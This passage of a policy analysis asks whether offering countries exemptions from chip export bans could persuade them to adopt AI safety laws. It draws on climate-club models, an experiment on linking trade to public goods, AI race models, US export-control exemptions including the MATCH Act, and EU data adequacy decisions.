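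One of his examples fits the adoption formula closely. Suppose the other high-income countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would cost it $11.6 billion a year in extra emission cuts and save it $3.4 billion in climate damage, so without a penalty it stays out. A 4% tariff would cost it $15.6 billion as an outsider. Joining would then save it $19 billion in climate damage and tariff losses combined, more than the $11.6 billion cost of the emission cuts. As a member it would also gain $36.7 billion by levying the tariff on the remaining outsiders.

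A modest tariff improves the terms on which a large country trades, so club members gain from punishing outsiders and their threat to do so is easy to believe. A chip ban offers no such gain, because the government that imposes it gives up export sales. Nordhaus points out that most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, and his results depend on a penalty that doesn't hurt the club's members.

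| Minimum carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% for full participation |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% for full participation |
| $50 | 36% | 5% for over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Full participation not reached even at 10% |

With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. The club also failed when the tariff was too low for the carbon price. At a $50 carbon price and a 2% tariff, membership cycled among small groups with an average of 2.9 regions, and at $100 and 9% the average was 3.9. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average global carbon price than a $50 target, because most countries preferred to pay the tariff than join.

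This is because the cost of cutting emissions, C, rises steeply with the carbon price, while the tariff's cost to an outsider, p(1 − s)V, stays the same. An AI scheme would face the same trade-off. A modest threat might be enough to get countries to meet a test based on the four duties that most frontier laws share, but not one with the long list of conditions in S. 4214. If enough countries chose not to comply, a stricter test could leave the world with less regulation than a milder one.

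Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. The regions that joined typically traded a lot and had little carbon to cut. For AI, the easiest countries to recruit would be those that import many chips but have no frontier developer for a law like SB 53 to bind. The number of members could then look impressive even if the main developers remained outside.

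Nordhaus also tested a narrower penalty, a charge on the carbon in each imported product (the EU's carbon border levy is one example), and found that it did little to persuade countries to join. Most emissions come from things that never cross a border, such as electricity. An agreement to refuse AI products from uncertified countries could have the same weakness, because a country that exports few AI products would lose little by staying outside.

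All these results assume that governments maximise national income and apply what they ratify, so they leave out governments that ratify a rule without applying it. The results also depend on the cost of the rule. When Nordhaus varied the cost of cutting emissions by a factor of three, participation at the higher carbon prices changed considerably. He had engineering estimates of that cost, but a government considering an AI safety rule must also weigh the risk of falling behind a rival, which is much harder to estimate. The most important assumption is that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would prevent retaliation by amending trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid any response to them.

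### When outsiders can retaliate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, doubt that such a promise would hold. A country facing a tariff usually does better by answering with one of its own. They worked out what this does to a club of N identical countries. Let f be what a country gains by free-riding, and g what it gains from open trade with one partner compared with a trade war. If outsiders may not retaliate, joining can be the best choice whatever the others do. If they may, it never is. Linking trade to the rule then helps only if g(N − 1) is larger than f, and even in that case a country gains by joining only once the number of other members exceeds

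(N − 1)/2 + f/(2g).

This tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. Below it, members face a trade war with the majority, so each country waits for the others to join and the club may never form, even though all of them would be better off in it. A treaty can avoid this problem by binding nobody until enough countries have signed, as the ozone treaty did. A government can then sign early without risking a trade war.

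The assumption of identical countries does not hold for chip supply. Belmark has no chips to withhold from Arden and would have to retaliate another way, perhaps with a tax on Arden's software or a halt to mineral exports. A small country may have nothing that Arden would miss, but China does, so retaliation matters most for China, whose participation is also the most in dispute.

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, allowed full retaliation in a much more detailed model, with 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. A core group commits first, and the others then decide whether to join. Those that stay out impose whatever tariffs and export taxes on members suit them best. For each core group, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

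| Founding members | Highest carbon price per ton with all countries in | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The best possible worldwide carbon price would cut emissions by 41%, so the largest core achieves about two-thirds of what is possible. Carbon border taxes that do not depend on the other country's policy achieve only 3.4% of what global cooperation would add. These results are more optimistic than Nordhaus's, even with retaliation, partly because the penalties are heavier. The typical trade tax in the model is about 17%, whereas the highest Nordhaus tested was 10%.

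The committed core also removes much of the problem that Barrett and Dannenberg describe, because no country has to guess whether a club will exist. Each new member also adds to the pressure on the rest. With the EU and the United States as founders, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join in the first round because they trade heavily with the core. China joins much later, and India and Australia join last. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour find this sequence with a procedure that assumes leaving a club becomes more costly as the club grows. They also checked, without that assumption, that no single country would want to leave the final club.

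The model is relevant to the dispute over whether an AI agreement needs China. In it, China eventually joins a climate club founded without it, but only if the club's rule is weak enough for China to accept as an outsider. The carbon price is $53 in that case and $89 if China is a founder. If AI works similarly, the chip-producing allies could start without China but would have to settle for a milder equivalence test. The comparison is loose, because the climate penalties cover nearly all trade, while a chip ban covers only one kind of product, though a valuable one.

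### A laboratory test of linking

*The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022) reports an experiment in which Barrett and Dannenberg tested their theory on 600 students at two German universities. The students played in groups of five, with 20 groups in each of six versions of the game. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. In each of 25 rounds, every student handed in a red or a black card and earned tokens worth four cents each. A red card benefited all five players. In the unlinked game, a player always earned more with black, though all five did better if everyone chose red. In the linked game, players who chose different colours also lost their gains from trade with each other, so a player earned more by matching the majority.

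After five unlinked rounds, the groups voted four times on which game to play. In the unilateral version, a single vote for the linked game made all five players play it. The multilateral version required three or four votes out of five, and anyone who had voted for the link then had to play red. It took three players playing red to make the others want to follow when the gains from trade were high compared with the gains from free-riding, and four when they were low.

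| Version | Groups linking after the first vote | Groups linking after the last vote | Red cards in linked groups, last phase | Tokens per round in linked groups, last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral, high gains from trade | 80% | 80% | 94% | 21.7 |
| Multilateral, high gains | 50% | 95% | 99% | 21.6 |
| Unilateral, low gains | 100% | 75% | 72% | 12.4 |
| Multilateral, low gains | 40% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 |

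Linking raised cooperation well above the level in unlinked groups, where between 17% and 36% of cards in the last phase were red. But linking was risky when one player could force it on the rest. In that version, every group with low gains from trade linked at the first opportunity, and average earnings fell from 11.3 to 10.8 tokens a round. Fewer than half of these groups ever coordinated successfully. Groups seldom recovered from a failure. In 15 of 18 cases, they either linked again and failed or gave up on linking.

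Multilateral groups took longer to start but did at least as well overall, and the worst of them did better than the worst unilateral groups. Some of this follows from the rules, since players who had voted for the link could not play black. When Barrett and Dannenberg kept the majority vote but dropped that obligation, groups did no better than under the unilateral rule, so the difference came from the obligation and not from the vote alone.

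S. 4214 resembles the unilateral version, because one country would link chips to safety laws for everyone. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, especially in its strong form, is closer to the multilateral version. The experiment's results support the multilateral version, but the game differed from the real situation in important ways. The students were all in the same position, and none of them controlled something the others could not make. A country with a near-monopoly on chips can make an effective threat even if most countries don't follow its lead. The students also had no other supplier, no lobby to satisfy and no way to fake a red card. The experiment is therefore better evidence that coordination can fail, even among people who can see the payoffs, than of how often it would fail among governments.

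### Models of an AI race

Climate models add up emissions, so a club with 90% of the world's emitters can achieve most of the benefit, but this may not hold for AI risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled competing developers that each have their own chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of avoiding disaster is then the product of each developer's chance of not causing one. With invented numbers, three developers that are each 99% safe give a 97% chance of no disaster, which falls to 78% if one of them is only 80% safe. In this model, a scheme that left out a single reckless developer would lose much of its value. Jensen and colleagues also modelled a version in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

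Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety. Researchers call the extra cost of making a system safe the "safety tax". The effect of more expensive computing power on safety depends on three quantities: how quickly safety improves with spending (α), how quickly performance improves with spending (β), and how much harder safety becomes as performance rises (θ). For identical developers, a higher price increases safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Otherwise, it cuts spending on safety by enough to make the world less safe. If safety and performance respond equally to spending, a higher price increases safety only if doubling a system's performance more than halves its odds of avoiding disaster, for the same spending on safety.

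An exemption scheme would act like a subsidy, making chips cheaper for some developers than for others. In the model, a very large subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy, however, can increase the danger. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually reduces the risk, but helping one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often increases it. If this carries over to countries, an exemption that is easy to obtain and a ban that is easy to evade would be a bad combination, because the qualifying countries would be only slightly more careful than the rest and would have only a small lead.

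The model cannot predict who would join because it leaves out developers' and governments' decisions about whether to accept a rule. Its subsidies are also unconditional, whereas an exemption would end if the country dropped its safety law. The threat of losing the exemption should make developers there more careful than the model implies.

Newer work examines that decision directly, mostly for two rival countries. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyzes when the leader in a race would agree to stop, and finds that even a country with an 80% chance of winning might join, depending on how much it values victory and how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, victory is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. With an 80% chance of winning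 and a 20% chance that the race ends in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, slightly less than the agreement. At a 10% risk, racing is worth 1.08, so the leader races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues mathematically that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Governments that believed the risk was this high would need little pressure from a chip ban to join, because B would be large, so the exemption matters most for governments that doubt the danger.

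A laggard can also offer concessions to make an agreement worthwhile for the leader, or the leader can compensate the laggard. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work by Stafford and Trager, who found that a leader has reason to share some technology with a rival in exchange for the rival leaving the race, provided the two are not too close in capability. Scholefield and colleagues report that benefit-sharing might also appeal to leading countries that want a larger share of the world market.

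Nordhaus leaves payments between countries out of his club because they can make an agreement unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can propose to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, and any new division can be upset in the same way. This is a problem for O'Keefe's plan to share the benefits of AI among members. A fixed entitlement, such as a set amount of computing time for every country that qualifies, would leave less to bargain over than a fund that members divide each year.

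Timing may be a harder problem for AI than for climate. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two countries each decide whether to pause or advance their AI programmes until the next review. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would most like to advance while the other pauses. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. A climate club has decades to punish a member that breaks its word. In this game, a country that breaks out undetected has already won, and nobody can punish it. An exemption that Arden reviews once a year would not deter a developer in Belmark that already had the chips and needed only six months to break out.

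## The record of exemptions from technology export controls

The United States already exempts some countries from its export controls if they adopt similar controls of their own. None of these exemptions concerns AI safety, but the Commerce Department, which runs them, would also run the export ban in S. 4214. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued three rules between September 2024 and January 2025 that favoured some countries over others, and Congress may soon add a fourth scheme, the MATCH Act. An exemption can be credited with a foreign law only if the law came later and the foreign government would not have passed it anyway, which is hard to establish in any of the four cases.

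### License Exception IEC, September 2024

In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began to require a licence to send certain new technologies to any country, allies included. The list covered quantum computers and their components, some machines for making advanced chips, metal 3D printers, and the technology for a newer type of transistor used in high-performance chips. According to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024), License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lifted the requirement for exports of those items to countries with equivalent controls.

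The bureau applies the test item by item. According to the law firm Covington, when the scheme began, exporters could send everything under one entry for quantum computing components to Canada without a licence, but only one of the categories to Australia, which had not matched the controls on the others. The bureau publishes the results in a table on its website, which Covington expected it to update as countries changed their laws.

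An AI scheme could copy this design. A country that regulated data centre security but did not require developers to test their models might qualify for a limited number of chips. It might qualify for large clusters only once it had both rules. This would give it a reason to take each further step, whereas S. 4214 offers either a full exemption or none.

The United States developed the standard for IEC jointly with other countries. Russia has vetoed additions to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists since its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, so the United States and partners including the UK, France, Spain, Canada and Italy worked out common entries without it. Officials call this arrangement "Wassenaar Minus One". Each country then had to put the entries into its own law, and some did so faster than others. IEC rewarded governments for fully adopting controls that many of them had already started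 to adopt.

It is hard to give the exemption much credit for other countries' controls. Canada and Australia qualified from the start, so they must have adopted their controls before the exemption existed, or at least before it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security also said that several countries had announced or implemented controls on quantum computing and chipmaking before the rule, and that it expected others to follow soon. Only countries added to the table later could have been responding to the exemption, and those that belonged to the group had another reason to act.

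The reward was also small. The bureau's policy was to presume approval of licences for the friendliest groups of countries, so an ally without matching controls could still buy the components after some paperwork and a wait. V in the adoption formula was therefore the value of avoiding the paperwork and delay, not the value of the goods. IEC may have led some governments to pass laws sooner, but it is unlikely to have persuaded any that objected to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the section of the regulations on licence exceptions, still included IEC in December 2025.

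### Dutch and Japanese controls, and the exemption that followed

The next exemption concerned chipmaking machines, a much larger business. The United States restricted sales of these machines to advanced Chinese factories in October 2022, but Dutch and Japanese companies could keep selling theirs. The three governments reportedly reached a deal, and in March 2023 Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls. Japan's covered 23 types of equipment and took effect in July, and the Dutch controls followed in September.

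These controls were weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official quoted by CSIS, told the Senate in February 2023 that under the deal, Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help Chinese factories make advanced chips. He added that neither ally would restrict sales to named companies, as the US Entity List does, or specifically control what China needed to build its own chipmaking machines. American officials also refused licences for controlled chips by default, whereas Japan reportedly did not do so for its machines.

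The delay between announcing and enforcing the controls also weakened them. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data cited by CSIS. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Delaying the ban in S. 4214 would carry a similar risk, because buyers could use the time to stockpile chips.

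No exemption was on offer in 2023, so diplomacy explains these controls better, though a threat may also have played a part. The United States had already used the foreign direct product rule on foreign-made AI chips bound for China, and the Dutch and Japanese governments could see that it might do the same with machines. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, in turn, warned that siding with the American controls "will not be without consequences". An outsider cannot tell how much each of these influenced the two governments.

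In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that it did so because Chinese companies were still buying machines from outside the United States that depended on American technology. Under the new rule, a foreign company needed an American licence to send certain machines to China. The bureau exempted companies in named countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and companies in any other country that had implemented equivalent controls. Firms with a parent company in China could not use either exemption.

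The named countries did not have to match American controls. The bureau said it chose them because their governments belonged to multilateral export control groups and had the authority to control the machines. It did not ask whether they had fully used that authority. The Netherlands and Japan therefore kept their exemption even where their controls were weaker than the American ones, and this rule gave them no reason to tighten those controls.

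The bureau also left South Korea off the exemption list, and its stated reasons do not explain why. South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and CSIS counts it among the allies able to restrict chipmaking machines. Its companies became subject to American controls on machines and fast memory sold to China from South Korea itself. CSIS notes that the country could gain an exemption later by adopting equivalent controls. This was a real conditional exemption, with valuable exports at stake. But the rule took effect on 2 December and companies had to comply with most of it by 31 December, so no government could have changed its law in time to avoid the restriction.

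The Dutch and Japanese controls came more than a year before this exemption, so they cannot have been a response to it. They may help explain why the two countries were on the list, in which case the exemption rewarded past cooperation. Such a reward can encourage other governments to cooperate next time if they expect to keep any exemption they receive.

### The AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025

The Biden administration's last major export rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, covered AI chips and applied to nearly the whole world. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes how the rule sorted countries into three groups. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred from buying the chips. All other countries formed a large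 middle group, and each had a quota of up to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, from 2025 to 2027.

A government in the middle group could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with the United States. Data-centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported on their operations in detail. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. Trusted cloud companies could place no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country. The largest data centres remained prohibited in much of the world, and the rule restricted where companies could store the weights of models trained in them.

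Most of these terms bound companies rather than governments. They were meant to prevent smuggling and theft and to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries. A company could meet them without testing a model for dangerous abilities, and a country could receive its quota without having an AI safety law.

The rule also set out no way for a country to move from the middle group to the top one. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and India were in the middle group, while Germany was in the top one, and several governments complained. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted a clearer path, but they advised the administration not to say exactly which reforms would be enough, in order to keep its bargaining power.

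That advice suits a government that wants concessions on many subjects better than it suits a safety scheme, because a country can't legislate to meet a standard it doesn't know and has to wait for a negotiation. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy themselves doubted that the State and Commerce Departments could handle dozens of negotiations at once, pointing out that the Biden administration had needed months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and an Emirati company. A published equivalence test would avoid much of this negotiating.

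The quota put little pressure on most countries. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that most data centres hold far fewer than 50,000 such chips. India was likely to reach the limit quickly, but a smaller country could have ignored the offer of a larger quota for years. Each company could also buy about 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and a buyer could multiply that allowance by setting up shell companies.

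Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the diplomatic damage of giving dozens of countries second-tier status. American chip and cloud companies had also wanted easier access to foreign markets. The rule lasted only four months, too short a time to judge whether its tiers would have changed any country's policy. A government that had hurried to meet American terms in February would have gained nothing, and other governments may remember that when the next scheme appears.

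Some of the rule's text remained in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations after the rule ended. In December 2025 they still included a licence exception for model weights, tied to a list of favoured countries. In practice the administration has relied mostly on individual decisions, such as its chip deals with Gulf states. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the administration also considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case.

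Congress may now write some of the policy into law. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. As Faisal describes them, neither bill offers countries better access to chips in return for passing a new law. But tracking would make a later exemption scheme easier to enforce, and Belfield's plan starts with a similar measure.

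### The MATCH Act's deadline for allies

The third bill in the same package is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It covers chipmaking machines and would replace the open-ended 2024 exemption with a deadline.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, dated 27 March 2026, requires American agencies to list, within 60 days, the machines that China and other countries of concern cannot make well in large numbers, and the factories that should not have them. Meanwhile, diplomats ask the allies that produce such machines to stop selling them to those countries, and to stop selling equipment to the listed factories or servicing it there. After 150 days, the agencies must either certify that all these allies have complied or send Congress a list of those that have not. They then apply American controls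 to machines exported from the allies on that list, either directly or by restricting the American components in them.

An ally can have the American controls lifted later by adopting its own. The Commerce and State Departments judge compliance, in coordination with the Energy and Defense Departments, so most of the officials judging it have security or foreign policy duties. If the ally then weakens its controls, the agencies have 60 days to notify Congress and restore the American ones.

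The equivalence test is whether an ally's controls have "the same practical effect" as American ones. This is a better standard than matching text, because two countries with identical lists of controlled goods could get very different results. CSIS gives the example of Japan, which in 2019 began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese companies legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, and the supply continued.

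The bill has changed since March. In June Representative Baumgartner of Washington offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The revision, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), gave allies more time and softened several demands. Congressional negotiators have since produced another version. Faisal reported some of its terms on 4 December, when the text was not yet public.

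| Term | House bill, March 2026 | Baumgartner amendment, June 2026 | Negotiated version, December 2026 (Faisal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 240 days | 150 days |
| Possible extension | Up to 90 days, once | Up to 60 days, once | Not yet public |
| Licences to export to listed factories | Refused | Presumed refused | Not yet public |
| Servicing machines at those factories | Needs a licence, which agencies refuse | Needs a licence | Needs US permission |
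| What brings US controls back | Ally weakens, suspends or revokes its controls | The same, including by how it handles licences | Not yet public |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years | Not yet public |

The June text's most useful change for an AI scheme is that it makes lax licensing by an ally a ground for restoring American controls. Under the March text, a government could keep a strict law, approve most licence applications, and argue that it had not weakened its controls. The June text also requires the agencies to give Congress their evidence that an ally qualifies and to explain how they will keep monitoring it. S. 4214 has no such protection against allies that comply only on paper.

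The June amendment would also let the Commerce Department act by "removing existing license exemptions" that allies hold for chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan could therefore lose the exemptions they received in December 2024 even if they had not relaxed any controls, because Congress had raised the standard. A country that grants exemptions may have good reasons to raise its standard as technology changes, but if it does so after only two years, other governments will suspect that complying will keep them exempt only briefly.

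The act has a good chance of becoming law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures to the defence bill. The House approved its own defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report of 3 December relayed by Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so any measure in the final text will probably become law.

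### The Dutch objection and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government has opposed the act since at least June, when cabinet members were in Washington about the bill for the second time in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). By November, the government was calling the act's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

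Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it". His main priority was to remove the act from the defence bill, according to *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Ten Dutch lawmakers wanted the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial parts.

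Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), citing Politico. Germany has its own industrial interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He offered closer coordination "on an equal footing" and did not threaten countermeasures, although the EU has a law for them, the Anti-Coercion Instrument.

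The sponsors argue in the bill's opening section that adversaries are exploiting gaps in current controls and that the United States and its allies should align their rules to close those gaps and "ensure a level global playing field". Wolf's 2023 testimony supports their point about a level playing field. He said that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to export items and services to China that their American competitors could not. The June amendment goes further and forbids any extension of the deadline that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. That clause protects American market share as well as security, and it gives the Dutch some reason to doubt the sponsors' motives.

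Sefcovic replies that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". He and the sponsors may be describing different things, since a licensing system can stop every shipment that its own law forbids and still allow sales that American law would block. If so, the dispute is about how strict the Dutch rules should be, which the Dutch government wants to keep deciding for itself, rather than how well the Netherlands enforces them.

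The complaint of coercion is stronger here than it was for IEC. Dutch companies can now sell machines to China under Dutch licences, and the act would end some of those sales. Faisal reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. If the Dutch government adopts matching controls, ASML loses the restricted part of that business, and if the government refuses, American controls are meant to block the same sales. By complying, the Netherlands would keep authority over its own licences and spare its companies a dispute with American regulators, but its exporters would gain little.

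Under the adoption formula, the Netherlands would be hardly worse off refusing than complying, so it has more reason to fight the bill than to match it, and the Dutch government has fought it so far. An AI chip exemption would be a better bargain, because a country that complied would get chips its own developers could use.

The Netherlands is also better placed to retaliate than most countries, because American chip designers depend on factories that use ASML's machines. In 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that allies facing broad American restrictions might refuse to help with new controls on China or even roll back existing ones. The Dutch parliament has since sent Congress a similar warning, arguing that Washington risks undermining the technological advantage it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).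 Retaliation would also hurt the ally, which has its own security reasons to keep advanced machines from the Chinese military. But if an ally did relax its controls, the MATCH Act could leave China with more machines than it has under the present rules.

### Controls on a rival, not duties at home

All four schemes were meant to make other countries restrict the same goods as the United States, or guard them as carefully. None required a country to make its own AI developers test their models, report incidents or obtain approval before release, and a country with no AI safety law could meet every condition in the MATCH Act.

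The evidence from export controls on China may carry over only partly to AI safety rules. Those controls cost an ally's exporters some sales, but they also slow down a military that the ally may fear, so its government has its own reason to act, even if it would choose milder controls. The temptation to free-ride is stronger with AI safety rules, so a government that accepted controls on China with little persuasion might still resist safety rules.

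Safety rules are also harder to check than export controls. American officials can compare lists of controlled machines and ask an ally how many licences it refused. A large lithography machine is difficult to hide, and its maker usually helps to install and maintain it. The MATCH Act's standard of practical effect would be just as desirable for AI safety, but it would be harder to apply because much of the evidence about a developer's safety tests is confidential.

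China could not qualify for any of these exemptions by changing its law. The December 2024 rule excludes companies with Chinese parents even when they operate from an exempt country, and the MATCH Act's definition of an allied supplier excludes China. The Diffusion Rule put China in the group that could not buy chips and set no conditions for leaving it. American officials have therefore never tested whether access to chips would persuade China to regulate its AI developers.

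## The record of data adequacy decisions

The EU's adequacy decisions are a closer precedent for AI safety rules than American export controls are, because adequacy depends on how a country regulates its own companies and public authorities. The EU granted the first of these exemptions in 2000, so there is a long record of what countries changed to qualify and what happened when a powerful country did not meet the standard.

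### How a country qualifies

The current rules are in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Under Article 44, an organisation may send personal data abroad only if it meets the regulation's conditions, which also apply if the recipient passes the data on to another country. Article 45 provides an exemption for countries that the European Commission decides have adequate protection, so organisations can send data there without further authorisation. A decision can also cover a single territory or sector.

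The Commission has to examine the country's laws and how they are applied, including whether individuals can go to court and how much access the police and intelligence agencies have to their data. It also considers whether the country has an independent authority with adequate powers to enforce the rules, and what treaty commitments the country has made.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2015 that "adequate" means "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. A country can use different methods as long as they work in practice, which is similar to the MATCH Act's standard of controls with the same practical effect.

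According to the European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* page, the Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board (a body of national regulators) gives an opinion, representatives of the member states approve it, and the Commission adopts it. The Commission must then monitor the country and review the decision at least every four years. If protection is no longer adequate, it must repeal, amend or suspend the decision and talk to the country about a remedy. However, the Commission's list of documents from 2019 to July 2026 contains reviews, extensions and renewals but no withdrawal. S. 4214 has almost none of these requirements for adopting, monitoring and reviewing decisions or for responding when protection is no longer adequate.

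### Other ways to send data

A company in a country without an adequacy decision can still receive European data. Under Article 46 of the GDPR, it can sign standard contract clauses written by the Commission, and a multinational can ask regulators to approve binding rules for its whole group. Article 49 allows some transfers with a person's explicit consent, or where a contract such as a hotel booking requires them. Companies can still use these options if the Commission withdraws a decision.

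An adequacy decision therefore mostly saves companies legal work and uncertainty. In the adoption formula, s is high because contracts can replace much of what the exemption provides, though not all of it. Since 2020, the sender has had to check whether authorities in the destination country could override the contract's protections. In 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Facebook users' data to the United States under such contracts. Small companies are also less able to pay for the legal advice.

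The designers of an AI scheme would face the same choice. If data-centre companies could get chips by individually accepting safety terms, their governments would have less reason to legislate, though the terms would at least bind the companies that held the chips.

### Many laws and few exemptions

Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* gives the total as of March 2025. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* counts only comprehensive laws. The EU recognises 16 countries and territories as having adequate data protection, according to a list from the law firm Conesa Legal, and has a separate decision for the European Patent Organisation. Data already flows freely among the 27 EU members, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Outside these 30 countries, roughly one in nine countries with a data privacy law has an exemption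 on Greenleaf's count, and one in seven on the lower count.

Most countries with a privacy law have therefore received no exemption for it. Some may have passed their law in the hope of qualifying later, and a count of adequacy decisions would miss this effect. The think tank CEPA attributes the spread of European-style laws partly to concerns other countries share with Europe and partly to their wish to keep data flowing. Motives are hard to separate in its example of Albania, whose law of December 2024 states that it follows the GDPR. Albania also wants to join the EU, which would require it to adopt EU law anyway.

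The dates give limited evidence of how much the EU's exemption has contributed to the spread of privacy laws. Sweden passed the first national privacy law in 1973, long before the EU had an exemption to offer. Greenleaf found that countries had added an average of 3.3 laws a year since then, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Since the start of 2020, the EU has made new adequacy decisions for only four countries: the UK, South Korea, the United States (for the third time) and Brazil. Imitation and the Brussels effect probably explain more of the new laws than the exemption does, since legislators can copy the GDPR and many companies already follow it.

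The exemption could influence the details of a country's law more than whether the country has one. Greenleaf (2025), in *Global data privacy laws 2025*, concluded for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new laws, so counting the countries that have a law misses much of the change.

### What the trade studies measure

How much a country will change its law depends partly on what the exemption is worth. *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2023) estimated this with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. After allowing for trade agreements and other data arrangements, it found that countries with adequacy decisions had 6% to 14% more digital trade than the model predicted. In another version of the paper,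 Hoekman, Ferracane and van der Marel (2023) reported that the decisions for the United States accounted for most of the increase.

The latest version, *Digital trade, data protection and the EU adequacy club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2026), estimates the gain in digital trade with the EU at 7–9% relative to non-digital trade. For a country with €1 billion of such trade, that is about €80 million, which is useful but unlikely to overcome strong opposition at home. Digital trade also rose between the exempt countries, but only when the United States was one of them. The size of this "club effect" varied by country under a second method, which compared each exempt country with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no exemption.

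These estimates rest on few cases. Ferracane and colleagues counted 14 decisions between 2000 and 2020, two of them for the United States. The EU also did not choose countries at random. If it favours partners whose digital trade is already growing quickly, some of the apparent gain would have come without a decision, and the models can only partly correct for this.

The studies measure trade, not legislation. To estimate the effect on legislation, a researcher would need to know when each government began seeking adequacy, including those that failed to get it. The researcher would then need to compare these governments' later amendments with those of similar countries that never sought it.

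### What countries changed to qualify

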